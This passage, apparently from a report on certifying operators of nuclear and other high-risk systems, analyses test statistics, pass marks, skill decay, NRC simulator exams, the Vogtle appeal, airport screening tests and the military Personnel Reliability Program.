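| 99% | 99.98% | 74% | less than 0.01 | 26.6 |
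| 99.65% | almost 100% | 90% | almost 0 | 32.4 |

An officer who knows exactly 90 percent of the material, just meeting the standard, fails more than a third of the tests. To have a 90 percent chance of a perfect score, an officer has to know about 99.65 percent of the material, or all but three or four questions in a bank of 1,000. An officer who knows that much has about a 2 percent chance of getting 36 perfect scores in a row.

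Wilson said that the officers caught cheating were bright and hadn't needed the answers to pass. This could be true under the model, in which an officer who knows 98 percent of the material would fail a test about once in ten years. The same officer would miss a perfect score on nearly half the tests, and would get three perfect scores in a month only 16 percent of the time.

### What the model assumes

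The calculation assumes that every test has 30 questions drawn at random from everything an officer should know, that the officer's knowledge stays the same all year, and that missing one question doesn't make missing another more likely. An officer who "knows" 95 percent of the material would answer 95 percent of the possible questions correctly, including lucky guesses.

Some of these assumptions will not hold on real tests. Officers who know which topics are coming can study them the night before and do better than the model predicts. Mistakes can also cluster, because someone who misunderstands one procedure may miss every question about it. Suppose an officer knows 92 percent of the material on half of the tests and 98 percent on the other half. The average is still 95 percent, but the officer would fail about four tests a year instead of two, and get about eleven perfect scores instead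 of eight.

These changes don't make it reasonable to expect scores of 100 percent. Wilson said Malmstrom, the Montana base where investigators found the cheating, had roughly 200 missileers, who would take about 600 tests a month. If everyone there knew 95 percent of the material and answered honestly, a commander should expect about 36 failures and 129 perfect scores each month. If nearly all of the scores are perfect, the commander can't tell from them alone whether the officers know more than 99 percent of the material, the tests are predictable, or the answers are circulating.

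A commander who expects 100 percent has also raised the pass mark without saying so. An officer who knows 95 percent of the material misses the official mark 6 percent of the time and the unofficial one 79 percent of the time. Studying a little harder won't help much, because getting from 95 percent to 99.65 means learning the answers to more than nine-tenths of the questions the officer still can't answer, which are probably the most obscure ones.

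Single scores are also a poor way to rank people. If one officer knows 97 percent of the material and another knows 95 percent, the second will score higher on about 22 percent of tests and tie on about 26 percent. NCCCO (2023), which certifies crane operators in the United States, gives a similar reason for reporting only passes and fails, which is that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more knowledge. Averages are more reliable. Over 36 tests without cheating, the first officer would have the higher average about 99 percent of the time. But knowing two percentage points more of the material may have little to do with being a good missileer, and the average is useless if some officers have seen the answers.

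### Choosing between false passes and false fails

To choose a sensible pass mark, a certifying body has to decide how much worse it is to pass an unsafe person than to fail a safe one. Suppose 100 officers take the 30-question test. Ninety are competent and know 95 percent of the material, while the other ten know 85 percent and aren't competent.

| Right answers needed | Competent officers who fail | Incompetent officers who pass |
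|---|---|---|
| 26 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| 27 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| 28 | 16.9 | 1.5 |
| 29 | 40.2 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 70.7 | 0.1 |

Raising the pass mark from 26 to 27 fails about two more competent officers for every incompetent one it stops, and this ratio grows with each further step. It is about seven from 27 to 28, more than twenty from 28 to 29, and about 75 from 29 to a perfect score. An Air Force that considered a false pass ten times as bad as a false fail should therefore choose 28.

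The right pass mark depends on who takes the test. If half of the officers were incompetent, raising the mark from 27 to 28 would fail more incompetent officers than competent ones. The right mark for trainees, many of whom aren't ready, might therefore be too strict for officers who have been doing the job well for years.

A longer test reduces both kinds of error, but each added question helps less than the one before. The random error in a percentage score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions, for example 120 instead of 30.

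The Air Force already asks each missileer about 90 questions a month, so it could get some of this benefit without writing more questions. An officer who knows 95 percent of the material has about a 17 percent chance of failing at least one of the three monthly tests. If the Air Force combined them into a single score and required 81 right answers out of 90, that officer's chance of failing would be 1.5 percent. But an officer who knows 85 percent would pass about 12 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when officers must pass all three tests separately. Combining the tests could also let an officer make up for ignorance of the launch codes by knowing the rest of the weapon system well. Separate tests make sense if each subject is essential, but each test then needs enough questions to be reliable.

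To measure reliability directly, examiners would have to test the same people twice, which is often impractical. The usual substitute, described in the NRC's guidance, is to divide a single test into halves and calculate how closely people's scores on the two halves agree. The average over all possible ways of halving the test is called Cronbach's alpha, and 1 means perfect agreement. By a standard formula, a test with an alpha of 0.6 would reach 0.75 if it were twice as long and about 0.82 if three times as long. At a small plant, alpha may be low even for a good exam, because when people all know the job about equally well, their scores differ mainly by luck.

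Retakes make false passes more likely. An officer who knows 85 percent of the material has a 32 percent chance of passing in one attempt, 54 percent in two and 69 percent in three, without learning anything in between. The Code of Federal Regulations therefore bars operators at new reactors who fail a requalification exam from licensed duties until they have completed any necessary retraining and passed a retake. Under NRC guidance, the retake must cover the whole part they failed, so an operator who fails three practical tasks out of five has to do five again.

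### How fast skills fade

A pass shows only what an operator knew on the day of the exam. An operator who barely meets the standard that day will fall below it if they forget anything, and may stay there until the next exam. The pass mark therefore needs to be far enough above the standard to allow for forgetting, or operators need enough practice between exams to prevent it.

The best general estimates of how fast skills fade come from *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis that combined 1,344 results from 457 reports. It covers skills involving some physical action that people stopped using after training. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations a month, and speed by about 0.06. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

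At that rate, someone of average accuracy would lose almost one standard deviation in a year. They would then be less accurate than about 83 percent of people who had just finished training.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) found even larger losses in 189 results from 53 articles. Performance had barely changed immediately after training, but it had dropped by 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without use. People lost mental skills faster than physical ones, which is a concern for jobs that consist mostly of reading instruments and making decisions. They also seemed to forget less when they had to recognise an answer than when they had to recall it. A multiple-choice exam tests recognition, so it may miss some of the forgetting that would matter in an emergency, when operators have to recall what to do.

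These averages are only a rough guide to how fast operators' skills fade. About 88 percent of the results that Arthur and colleagues analysed came from laboratories, where people often learn a task that they have no reason to remember. Medical skills are closer to operators' work, but they fade at very different rates. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, reports that skill in defibrillation and emergency airway care declines four to six months after training, while skill in inserting a dialysis catheter lasts for more than a year. In one study, trainee surgeons lost all their skill at keyhole shoulder surgery after six months without practice. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners kept about 76 percent of their gain in speed and 68 percent of their reduction in errors after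 a year, though the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 92 percent.

Practice beyond basic competence slows forgetting, and so does spreading the practice out. According to *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, another systematic review, people who trained in CPR repeatedly kept the skill better than people who trained once. Many of the studies followed people for only a short time, and several had a moderate to high risk of bias.

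### From monthly tests to two-yearly exams

The intervals between tests vary enormously. The losses in this table apply the 2025 meta-analysis's monthly rates to someone who never practises between tests:

| Interval | Example | Loss of accuracy (standard deviations) | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Missileers' written tests; aircrews' test on emergency steps | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 3 months | Aircrews' questions on their aircraft | 0.24 | 0.18 |
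| 12 months | Reactor operators' operating test under Part 55 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 17 months | Aircrews' full evaluation | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| 24 months | Longest interval for reactor operators' requalification exam under Part 53 | 1.92 | 1.44 |

The figures for the longest intervals are probably too high, because forgetting usually slows down with time. They also don't describe a typical operator, who uses many of these skills at work and trains between exams. The NRC requires continuous requalification training for reactor operators, so someone who takes an exam every two years doesn't go two years without practice.

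The skills that operators never use on an ordinary shift are the most likely to fade. A reactor operator reads instruments every day but may go a whole career without seeing a serious loss of coolant. Certifying bodies should test operators on these rare, urgent tasks often, or have them rehearse them, and can test everyday tasks less often.

The aircrew schedule in the table follows this principle. Wilson told reporters in the U.S. Air Force briefing that crews take a monthly test called Bold Face, on steps they must remember no matter how stressful the situation is. Every three months they answer questions from a file on the important features of their aircraft, including its warnings and cautions. The full evaluation every 17 months typically includes one written test with reference books and one without, simulated emergencies, and a real mission with an evaluator watching. Missileers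 had no equivalent of Bold Face, although they took more written tests than aircrews did.

Part 53 partly goes against this principle. Operators with individual licences must take a requalification exam at least every 24 months, but a plant may propose a longer interval for generally licensed operators, who work at reactors that shouldn't need them in an accident. Under NRC guidance, the plant can justify this with evidence such as operators' performance, staff turnover and experience elsewhere in the industry. Less frequent exams save money, but these operators have to act less often and so get less practice, which means their emergency skills may fade fastest. If the NRC approves a longer interval, it should at least ask how often operators will rehearse an emergency in the meantime.

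### What frequent testing costs

The best reason to test often is to find problems early. If an officer's knowledge slips from 95 to 85 percent, the chance of passing all three monthly tests is about 3 percent, so the Air Force will almost certainly find out within a month. If the same thing happens to someone who takes an exam every two years, the next exam will be a year away on average.

But the tests take time. Suppose each of the missileers' tests takes an hour, plus two hours of preparation. That comes to 108 hours a year for each officer, and for 200 officers it is about the working time of 12 people. They could have spent some of that time in the simulator. Missileers did have simulator sessions, but Wilson said these had all turned into evaluations. Officers who expect a grade have a good reason to avoid mistakes and hide weaknesses, which training is supposed to bring out.

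Frequent tests also produce more false alarms, in which competent people fail. A group of 200 missileers who were all at 95 percent would fail about 440 tests a year. If each failure took an officer off duty for a week, about eight of the 200 would be missing at any time.

More frequent testing also gives officers more reason to cheat. An officer who knows 95 percent of the material has about a 6 percent chance of failing a single annual test, a 22 percent chance of failing at least one of four quarterly tests, and a 90 percent chance of failing at least one of 36. If one failure can damage a career, even honest officers who take 36 tests a year have good reason to worry. Examiners also need over a thousand questions a year for each officer, so they will be tempted to reuse old ones, and the answers officers share will stay useful for longer.

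Even when tests are infrequent, people have a strong reason to cheat if everything depends on one exam. A reactor operator who fails the exam held every two years, for example, has to stop work until passing a retake. It is better to practise often without recording scores, and to attach serious consequences only to fewer, longer, well-guarded tests.

Some frequent tests can avoid the problem because their material isn't secret. Pilots already know the Bold Face steps, and the Air Force gives them the quarterly question file in advance, so there is little to leak. The Air Force wants them to memorise every answer. This works only when the list contains everything the crew has to remember, whereas a reactor licensing exam can only sample what operators need to know.

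## Testing performance in simulators and on the job

In the walk-through part of the NRC's operating test, an examiner gives one applicant a series of short tasks in the simulator and around the plant. In the simulator test, up to three applicants work as a crew to run a copy of the control room during simulated equipment failures.

### The walk-through

An applicant for an operator's licence does 15 tasks. Four concern plant-wide duties, eight use systems in the control room, and three involve equipment elsewhere in the plant. An applicant for a senior operator's licence also does 15 if they have never been a licensed operator, but a licensed operator upgrading to a senior licence does ten.

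Every task has at least two critical steps, and the applicant has to complete them all. The NRC lets applicants correct a missed step if the mistake hasn't left the plant in a worse state. For first-time applicants, four to six of the tasks include a complication that rules out the normal method, so they have to find another one in the procedures.

Applicants shouldn't open valves on a running reactor, so during tests in the plant they describe what they would do. They have to say, for example, that they are turning the handwheel clockwise and watching the stem move inward until they feel resistance, not just point at the valve and say it's closed. The examiner tells them what the lights and gauges would show, and has to avoid revealing a mistake by a change of tone.

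The pass mark is 80 percent, or 12 of the 15 tasks. If the tasks are independent, someone who can do 90 percent of all such tasks will pass about 94 percent of the time, and someone who can do 70 percent will pass about 30 percent of the time. The plant-wide duties have their own minimum score, but the three tasks out in the plant don't, so an applicant could fail all three and still pass.

### One scenario from start to finish

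A simulator scenario usually lasts 60 to 90 minutes and must include at least two critical tasks, which are actions the crew has to get right to keep the plant and the public safe. For each task, the crew must get a signal that action is needed, be able to see the effect of what it does, and have a real chance of succeeding. Each task also needs a measurable standard. The NRC's example of a bad standard is "if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch (psi), start pump XYZ", because an operator who waited until the pressure was zero would still meet it.

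In an illustrative scenario, a pressurised-water reactor is at 75 percent power. Its main feedwater pumps supply water to the steam generators, where the water boils and carries heat away from the reactor. One of the plant's two backup feedwater pumps is out for repair.

| Event | What happens | What the crew should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shift begins normally | Raise power as planned |
| 2 | A faulty sensor opens a relief valve on the pressuriser | Close the valve before falling pressure shuts the reactor down, and check the plant's operating limits |
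| 3 | One main feedwater pump starts to vibrate, then stops | Follow the procedure for a lost pump and reduce power |
| 4 | The other main pump stops, and the reactor fails to shut down automatically | Shut it down by hand (critical task) |
| 5 | The remaining backup pump fails to start automatically | Start it by hand (critical task) |

Before the scenario starts, the applicants get a briefing like the one at a normal change of shift. A plant employee runs the simulator, triggers the failures on the examiners' signal, and plays the people the crew telephones. If failures come too quickly, one can hide another, but a long wait makes the applicants anxious because they know something is coming.

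The vibrating pump lets the examiners see how the crew handles a problem that slowly gets worse. A sudden failure often leaves operators with little to do but watch. Event 5 is there because the NRC wants at least one failure to happen after the crew has started its emergency procedures and to affect the crew's choices. If a second backup pump were available, the failure would hardly affect those choices.

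The operator has to start the pump before the water in the steam generators drops to the level at which the procedures call for a different way of cooling the reactor. The scenario ends once the pump is running and the level is rising. The examiners then compare notes and ask the applicants about anything unexpected they did.

### From mistakes to a grade

Examiners grade operators on four competencies: diagnosing problems, following procedures, working the controls, and communicating. Senior applicants are also graded on directing the crew and applying the plant's operating limits. Each competency consists of three or four narrower skills, which start with 3 points each. Examiners deduct one point for an ordinary mistake, two for a significant one, such as causing an avoidable automatic shutdown, and three for failing a critical task. They deduct less for communication mistakes. The weighted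 average for each competency normally has to be above 1.8.

Suppose the operator in the example doesn't notice the open relief valve in event 2, and a colleague closes it in time. The operator still loses two points, because the NRC grades what would have happened without the colleague's help. The operator then starts the backup pump too late and loses three more.

Whether the operator passes depends on which skill the examiner records the second mistake under. The competency for working the controls covers three skills of nearly equal weight: using the right control accurately and in time, understanding the system, and taking over from failed automatic equipment. The valve mistake belongs under the first. If the late pump start goes there too, that skill's score drops to zero, the minimum, so the competency averages 1.98 and the operator passes. If it goes under the third skill, the average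 is 1.33 and the operator fails. The NRC's guidance supports both choices, because it usually puts late actions under the first skill but lists starting a standby pump as an example of taking over from automatic equipment.

An applicant who fails more than one critical task fails the simulator test, regardless of their average scores. This rule was new in the twelfth revision, according to the NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Training on Changes* (2021). Without it, an applicant who failed two critical tasks in different competencies but made no other mistakes could have passed, because each competency would still have scored about 2.0.

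An applicant can fail one critical task and still pass, which is hard to reconcile with the definition of a critical task. But a rule that allowed no failures would fail many good operators. An applicant who faces six critical tasks and has a 95 percent chance of completing each fails about 3 percent of the time under the current rule and would fail 26 percent of the time under the stricter one. An applicant with a 70 percent chance on each task passes 42 percent of the time under the current rule and would pass 12 percent under the stricter one.

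Examiners can also recommend a different result from the one the points give. They might fail someone for a single mistake with serious safety consequences, or pass someone who made many mistakes that had almost no effect on safety. Either decision needs a written explanation and the agreement of NRC headquarters.

### The Vogtle appeal

Charlissa Smith worked at the Vogtle plant and hadn't held an operator's licence before. In 2011 she passed the operating test for a senior licence but failed the written exam, as did five of her colleagues. Their employer planned to ask the NRC to excuse all six from repeating the operating test, but left Smith out of the request after calls and emails with NRC examiners. She had to take both parts again in 2012, and she passed the written exam and the walk-through but failed the simulator test.

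Smith asked the NRC to review the grading. A staff panel agreed with her that three of the alleged mistakes shouldn't count, but it also re-examined a mistake she hadn't disputed. When she needed to close a relief valve, she had first turned its switch to open. The examiners hadn't treated this as a critical task when they planned the scenario or graded it. During the review they said they had graded it wrongly, and the panel agreed. This lowered one of her ratings from 2 to 1, on a scale that then ran from 1 to 3, and that change alone made her fail.

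She demanded a hearing and represented herself. In the NRC Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Initial Decision* (2014), three administrative judges ruled in her favour. They found that the staff had double-counted some of Smith's mistakes but nobody else's, and had created a new critical task for her alone, without the measurable standard that the NRC's rules required. She would have passed under the criteria the staff applied to the rest of her class. The judges ordered the staff to issue the licence if she met the remaining requirements, such as the medical ones. They also found that the staff had no good reason to discourage her employer from asking to excuse her from the second operating test.

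Smith had argued that the 2012 team was biased because two of its members had also examined her in 2011. A manager from the NRC's regional office looked into this before the hearing and couldn't substantiate it. But even unbiased examiners can give people different tests. They had to decide whether an action was a mistake, which skill it belonged to, and whether it was critical, and they treat people unequally if they reopen those questions for just one person.

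The best argument for the staff is that a dangerous mistake is still dangerous if the examiners overlook it at first. If so, the staff should have looked for similar mistakes by the other applicants. The NRC's standards already called for regional offices to check whether the outcome of an appeal affected anyone else's result. The ruling didn't settle whether Smith was a safer operator than someone who failed, because it compared her treatment with that of her classmates, and the criteria applied to them could have been too lenient.

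The NRC then reviewed its whole licensing process, although the judges hadn't told it to. In November 2014, a team of six made 23 recommendations on consistent grading, excused tests, appeals and the choice of examiners. By June 2015 the agency had adopted 22 of them, 19 without changes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, which praised the effort.

The current standards would make a repeat less likely. Examiners must decide right after the scenario whether an applicant's actions created a new critical task, and any new task must meet the same criteria as a planned one. The standards also tie a mistake's severity to the plant's emergency levels, so a mistake that would lead to a general emergency (the highest level) is critical, while one that would lead only to an alert is significant. If examiners count one mistake against two skills, those skills must now belong to different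 competencies.

Revision 12 ended the option of recording operating tests on video, which probably makes appeals harder because a reviewer has to rely on the examiners' notes and the simulator's data. The NRC cites exam security and uniform conditions as its reasons, but it could keep the recordings itself and destroy them after the deadline for appeals.

### Grading a person or a crew

In the NRC's licensing test, one examiner normally follows each applicant, and the applicants take turns in different positions. A crew of two operators and one first-time senior applicant usually needs three scenarios. If a position is empty, a qualified plant employee fills it. The employee knows what will happen but must not coach the others. In requalification exams, the NRC also uses critical tasks to grade the crew as a whole.

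The Air Force tests missileers in the missile procedures trainer, a full mock-up of a launch centre. After the 2014 scandal, it gave performance there more weight in promotions, according to NPR's *To Stop Cheating, Nuclear Officers Ditch The Grades*. Lieutenant Colonel Barry Little, who ran training at F.E. Warren, said that crews had to make the right decisions as a team but that individuals didn't have to be perfect. This makes sense for a two-person job, since each person can catch the other's mistakes.

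A crew grade can hide a weak member. Suppose an officer makes a serious mistake in 20 percent of sessions. These mistakes will spoil only 2 percent of the crew's sessions if the officer's partner catches nine in ten of them, but 10 percent if the partner catches half. A commander who saw only crew grades might not notice the problem until the officer changed partners. The NRC's rule that applicants answer for mistakes their colleagues correct would reveal it before then.

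Airlines assess pilots both in simulators and on ordinary flights. In a traditional simulator check, pilots handle emergencies such as an engine failure on take-off, and a check pilot passes or fails each pilot. Many American airlines instead take part in the Federal Aviation Administration's Advanced Qualification Program, in which a crew flies a whole simulated trip and the check pilot also assesses how well the pilots work together. Check pilots also ride along on ordinary flights, where they can see routine habits that they can't see in a simulator session full of emergencies, but they rarely see an emergency.

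### Do examiners agree?

Checking whether examiners grade consistently requires two of them to grade the same performance without talking to each other. How often they agree can be misleading, because most candidates pass. If two examiners each passed 95 percent of candidates at random, they would agree about 90 percent of the time. Researchers therefore usually report how much better the agreement is than chance.

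The NRC's procedure produces little evidence of how often examiners agree. A chief examiner reviews every grade and rarely opposes one, but works from the first examiner's notes and doesn't grade the performance independently. The Vogtle case shows that examiners can disagree about something that matters. The panel rejected three of the mistakes that the first team had marked and doubled the penalty for a fourth. One appeal can't show how common such disagreements are, especially as people are most likely to appeal close decisions.

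Airlines in the Advanced Qualification Program train check pilots by having them grade the same recorded flights and compare their grades. The comparison can reveal an examiner who is unusually strict, or a standard that examiners interpret differently.

A short test would be unreliable even if examiners agreed perfectly. Medical schools have studied this with actors who play patients. Examiners who watch the same consultation usually agree fairly well, but a student who does well with one patient may do badly with the next. Adding patients therefore tends to improve the test more than adding examiners. If reactor operators' performance varies in the same way, the NRC would learn more from adding a scenario than from adding a second examiner.

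### What a few scenarios can prove

Suppose an operator succeeds in a fraction *p* of all the emergencies that an examiner might choose. The chance of succeeding in *n* of them in a row is *p*^*n*. To find the lowest success rate that is reasonably consistent with a perfect record, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an operator passes all three scenarios in a test, the 95 percent lower bound on the share of emergencies they can handle is about 37 percent, because someone who can handle only that share will still pass all three one time in 20.

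| Successes without a failure | 95 percent lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

At 90 minutes each, 299 scenarios would take about 450 hours, and examiners would have to write them all.

The bound may be too pessimistic. An operator applicant must handle at least four equipment failures and two major accidents over the whole test. If those were six independent trials, the bound would be 61 percent. They aren't fully independent, because someone who gets confused early in a scenario may stay confused, so the right figure is probably between the two bounds.

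The bound can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the emergencies the operator will face. Examiners can only choose accidents that someone has thought of and the simulator can reproduce. Applicants also know they are taking a test, while a real accident might begin at four in the morning after months without a problem.

Examiners also need other evidence, most of which comes from before the test. At Vogtle, only 10 of the 20 people who started the course reached the NRC's exams. Suppose 90 percent of those who reach the exam can handle 98 percent of emergencies, and the other 10 percent can handle only 60 percent. If passing requires handling three simulated emergencies, the weaker operators make up about 2.5 percent of those who pass, down from 10 percent of those tested. Three scenarios are a useful last check on a group that is already good,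 but they would be a poor way to choose operators from the general public.

Later tests add more evidence. If an operator's annual tests include two scenarios each, passing them all for six years adds 12 successes to the original three and raises the bound to 82 percent, assuming the operator's skill hasn't changed. Supervisors also see how the operator deals with minor faults.

A regulator can also combine results across operators. If 100 operators each succeed in three scenarios, their average success rate is very likely above 99 percent. This is good evidence for the training programme, but it is much weaker evidence about any one operator, because a few poor operators could easily have succeeded by luck.

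### Tests during real work

Some employers can test people without warning during an ordinary shift. In a method called threat image projection, airport X-ray machines can add a false image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the machine shows whether it inserted the image. If it didn't, the screener treats the threat as real. The machine also alerts screeners when they miss a false image, and it records the results.

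The main advantage of testing screeners on the job with false images is the number of trials, which makes the results far more precise than those of any simulator exam. A screener who sees 500 false images in a year and catches 400 has a detection rate of 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

False images also make screeners more alert, because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed about 7 percent of the tools. When only 1 percent of the pictures did, they missed about 30 percent. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner and decide more readily that nothing is there. Wolfe's group later found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners.

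Suppose one bag in 100,000 contains a real weapon and the machine adds an image of a false one to every fiftieth bag. Screeners will then see a threat about 2,000 times as often as they would without the false images. This should help them find real weapons too, as long as they can't tell the false ones from the real ones. If the machine keeps using the same few images, screeners may learn to recognise those and score well without getting better at finding anything else.

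False images test only whether the screener notices a threat on the screen. Covert testers, who try to carry forbidden items through a checkpoint, also test the body scanners and the searches of passengers and their bags. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. That is a detection rate of about 4 percent. Even allowing for luck, the true rate for such tests was probably no higher than 12 percent, so a few more tests wouldn't have changed the conclusion that detection was poor. A typical attacker might succeed less often, though, since the testers may have known the checkpoint's weaknesses.

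Covert tests of armed guards are dangerous because a guard might shoot the tester. The NRC stages mock attacks on nuclear power plants, normally every three years, and tells the plants about them in advance. These exercises can test whether guards can stop an attack they expect, but not whether they would notice an unexpected one.

Reactor operators have the same problem with rare events, but a plant can't safely use the airport's solution. An unnecessary bag search takes a few minutes, whereas a false reading in a real control room could lead an operator to shut down a healthy reactor or, worse, ignore the next real reading.

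## Vetting operators and monitoring their reliability

An operator who passes every exam and simulator test may still drink before a shift, hide an illness or sell secrets. The US Department of Defense uses its Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) to look for such problems before people start working with nuclear weapons and for as long as they continue. The department's manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended May 2022), sets out the rules. The Air Force reissued it with its own additions as *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024).

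The Personnel Reliability Program has two levels, critical and controlled. Missileers and nuclear bomber crews hold critical positions because they could help launch a weapon. So do technicians who have access to a weapon and know enough to tamper with it undetected. Controlled positions are for people such as guards and crane operators, who work close to the weapons but lack that knowledge. Cooks and clerks with no access to the weapons don't need certification.

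### Getting certified

The certifying official, usually the candidate's commander, makes the decision. A more senior officer must first screen and certify the commander.

The process starts with a background investigation. A critical position requires eligibility for a Top Secret clearance, and a controlled position requires eligibility for a Secret clearance. The investigation must normally have ended within the past five years, and investigators repeat it every five years. Some people who work on the command-and-control system also take random polygraph (lie detector) tests.

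Medical staff then read the candidate's health records, including mental health and dental records. They need permission from civilian candidates but not from military personnel. A specially trained medical adviser examines candidates in person only if the records are inadequate. The adviser alone decides which medical facts matter, but the commander decides whether the candidate is suitable.

The commander also reviews the candidate's personnel file and interviews the candidate in person. The interview can't be part of a routine briefing for newcomers. The commander has to explain the standards and the duty to report problems. Candidates must be emotionally stable, show that they could become good at the job, and have "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty".

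Commanders judge candidates against a list of nine kinds of problem, ranging from debt and drinking to security violations and sexual harassment. Each comes with reasons for leniency. A history of unpaid debts, for example, counts less against a candidate if a medical emergency caused the debts and the person has begun to repay them. Unexplained wealth is also a warning sign, since the person may be selling secrets.

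Six conditions automatically exclude a person. They include drug dealing, a severe substance use disorder, and ever having taken a drug that can cause flashbacks. Another is the commander's loss of confidence in the person, so commanders have much more freedom to exclude people than to keep them.

### Staying certified

Certified people remain under what the Defense Department calls continuing evaluation, which covers their behaviour on and off duty. Commanders must observe their people often, and everyone in the program must report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's. If someone works where the commander can't routinely observe them, the commander needs a plan to compensate, with measures such as extra interviews, drug tests and credit checks. The Air Force tests all of its certified military personnel for drugs every calendar year.

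When a problem appears, the commander has two options. One is suspension, which takes the person off nuclear duties without starting a case against them. It lasts up to three months, and the commander can extend it three months at a time, up to a total of a year. Any suspected suicidal behaviour leads to suspension until a mental health assessment is complete.

Decertification is much more serious. The commander has 15 working days to give the person written reasons, and a more senior reviewing official then has another 15 to examine the case. If the reviewing official agrees, the decision goes on the person's permanent record.

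A decertified person can return if the original reason no longer applies. Only the head of the service or agency can approve the return, and the person must then repeat the initial screening. Someone removed for an alcohol disorder must first complete intensive treatment, follow an aftercare programme strictly for a year, and get a favourable psychological evaluation.

### Two civilian counterparts

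The US Department of Energy, which builds and maintains the warheads, has a similar Human Reliability Program (HRP). According to the department's *Human Reliability Program*, the HRP uses continuous evaluation to find people whose judgement may be impaired by physical or mental illness, alcohol or drugs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) fitness-for-duty rules for nuclear power plants are narrower. In a background report for those rules, the NRC identified drug and alcohol abuse as the main threats to fitness, and emotional problems and stress at work as lesser ones.

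| | PRP | HRP | NRC fitness-for-duty rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | People who could launch, handle or guard nuclear weapons | People with access to certain nuclear materials, explosive devices and facilities | Mainly workers with unescorted access to nuclear power plants |
| Drug tests | Each service sets the frequency | Random, at least once a year | Random, with enough tests each year for half the workforce |
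| Psychological assessment | If records or behaviour raise a concern | Everyone | Under a separate NRC rule on access |
| Renewal | No fixed term, but a new investigation every five years | Every year | No fixed term |
| Who decides | The commander | An Energy Department official | The plant |

The NRC's rules also limit working hours, normally to 16 in any 24 hours and 72 in any week, because a sober and honest operator can still be too tired to work safely.

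### How many people lose their certification

The best publicly available figures are from the end of the Cold War. Herbert Abrams, a Stanford University physician who studied the risk of accidental nuclear war, compiled them for *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1991) from the Defense Department's annual reports.

| Year | People certified | Decertified that year | Share |
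|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1980 | 114,028 | 5,327 | 4.7% |
| 1985 | 101,598 | 3,293 | 3.2% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Over the 16 years from 1975 to 1990, commanders decertified about 66,000 people:

| Reason | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% |
| Court martial, serious convictions or contempt for the law | 10,660 | 16% |
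| Poor attitude or lack of motivation (recorded from 1978) | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

A falling decertification rate could mean that commanders chose better people or that they became less strict. Abrams found no evidence of laxer monitoring and attributed most of the decline to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the armed forces introduced in 1981. Drug cases fell sharply, while the share of decertifications for psychiatric or behavioural problems rose slightly, from about 24 percent in 1975 to 27 percent in 1990.

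The figures don't support Abrams's further conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were working with nuclear weapons at any one time. The number of unfit people on duty depends on how long they stay before someone notices. If that takes six months on average, 1,900 removals a year would mean about 950 unfit people on duty at once, and if it takes two years, about 3,800. Neither figure includes people who are never caught. Commanders also removed many of the 1,900 for reasons such as a poor attitude, which isn't the same as instability. When Abrams published earlier figures of about 5,000 removals a year, a Defense Department spokesman replied that the military was satisfied with the program, according to the *Los Angeles Times* (1985). The same figures can support concern or satisfaction, because each removal means that monitoring caught someone whom selection had failed to screen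 out.

The programme is now much smaller. *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, counted 10,603 people in the PRP at the end of 2016, including 5,919 in the Air Force and 3,880 in the Navy. The fall is partly a reclassification, because the Air Force had moved its guards to a separate programme that covered 36,464 people. The services still have to report decertifications by reason every year, but GAO didn't publish those numbers. If the 1990 rate still applied, the PRP would lose about 300 people a year.

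### What colleagues don't report

Continuing evaluation depends heavily on colleagues, who see far more than a commander does. This can fail, as it did at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where 1,024 people held PRP certification. In January 1989 Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine, killed himself while on guard duty at the base's weapons facility. According to Abrams, he had talked about suicide for weeks and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam, but nobody had reported it.

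A year later Shyam Drizpaul, who worked on the missile controls of the submarine *Michigan*, shot and killed two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk, then killed himself. The Navy found out afterwards that people knew he drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but none of this had reached his superiors.

Another missile technician at Bangor, Tommy Metcalf, murdered an elderly couple in July 1989. The Navy reviewed his records and reportedly found nothing wrong with his screening. Better reporting might have stopped Jelly and Drizpaul from working with weapons, but it isn't clear that any screening would have identified Metcalf.

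People have understandable reasons not to report a colleague. A report can end a friend's career, and whoever makes it may have to cover the friend's shifts. Most odd behaviour also turns out to be harmless. The Air Force learned about the answer-sharing at Malmstrom through an inquiry into drug use, not from a missileer reporting it as the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) required.

### Why it is so hard to screen for rare traits

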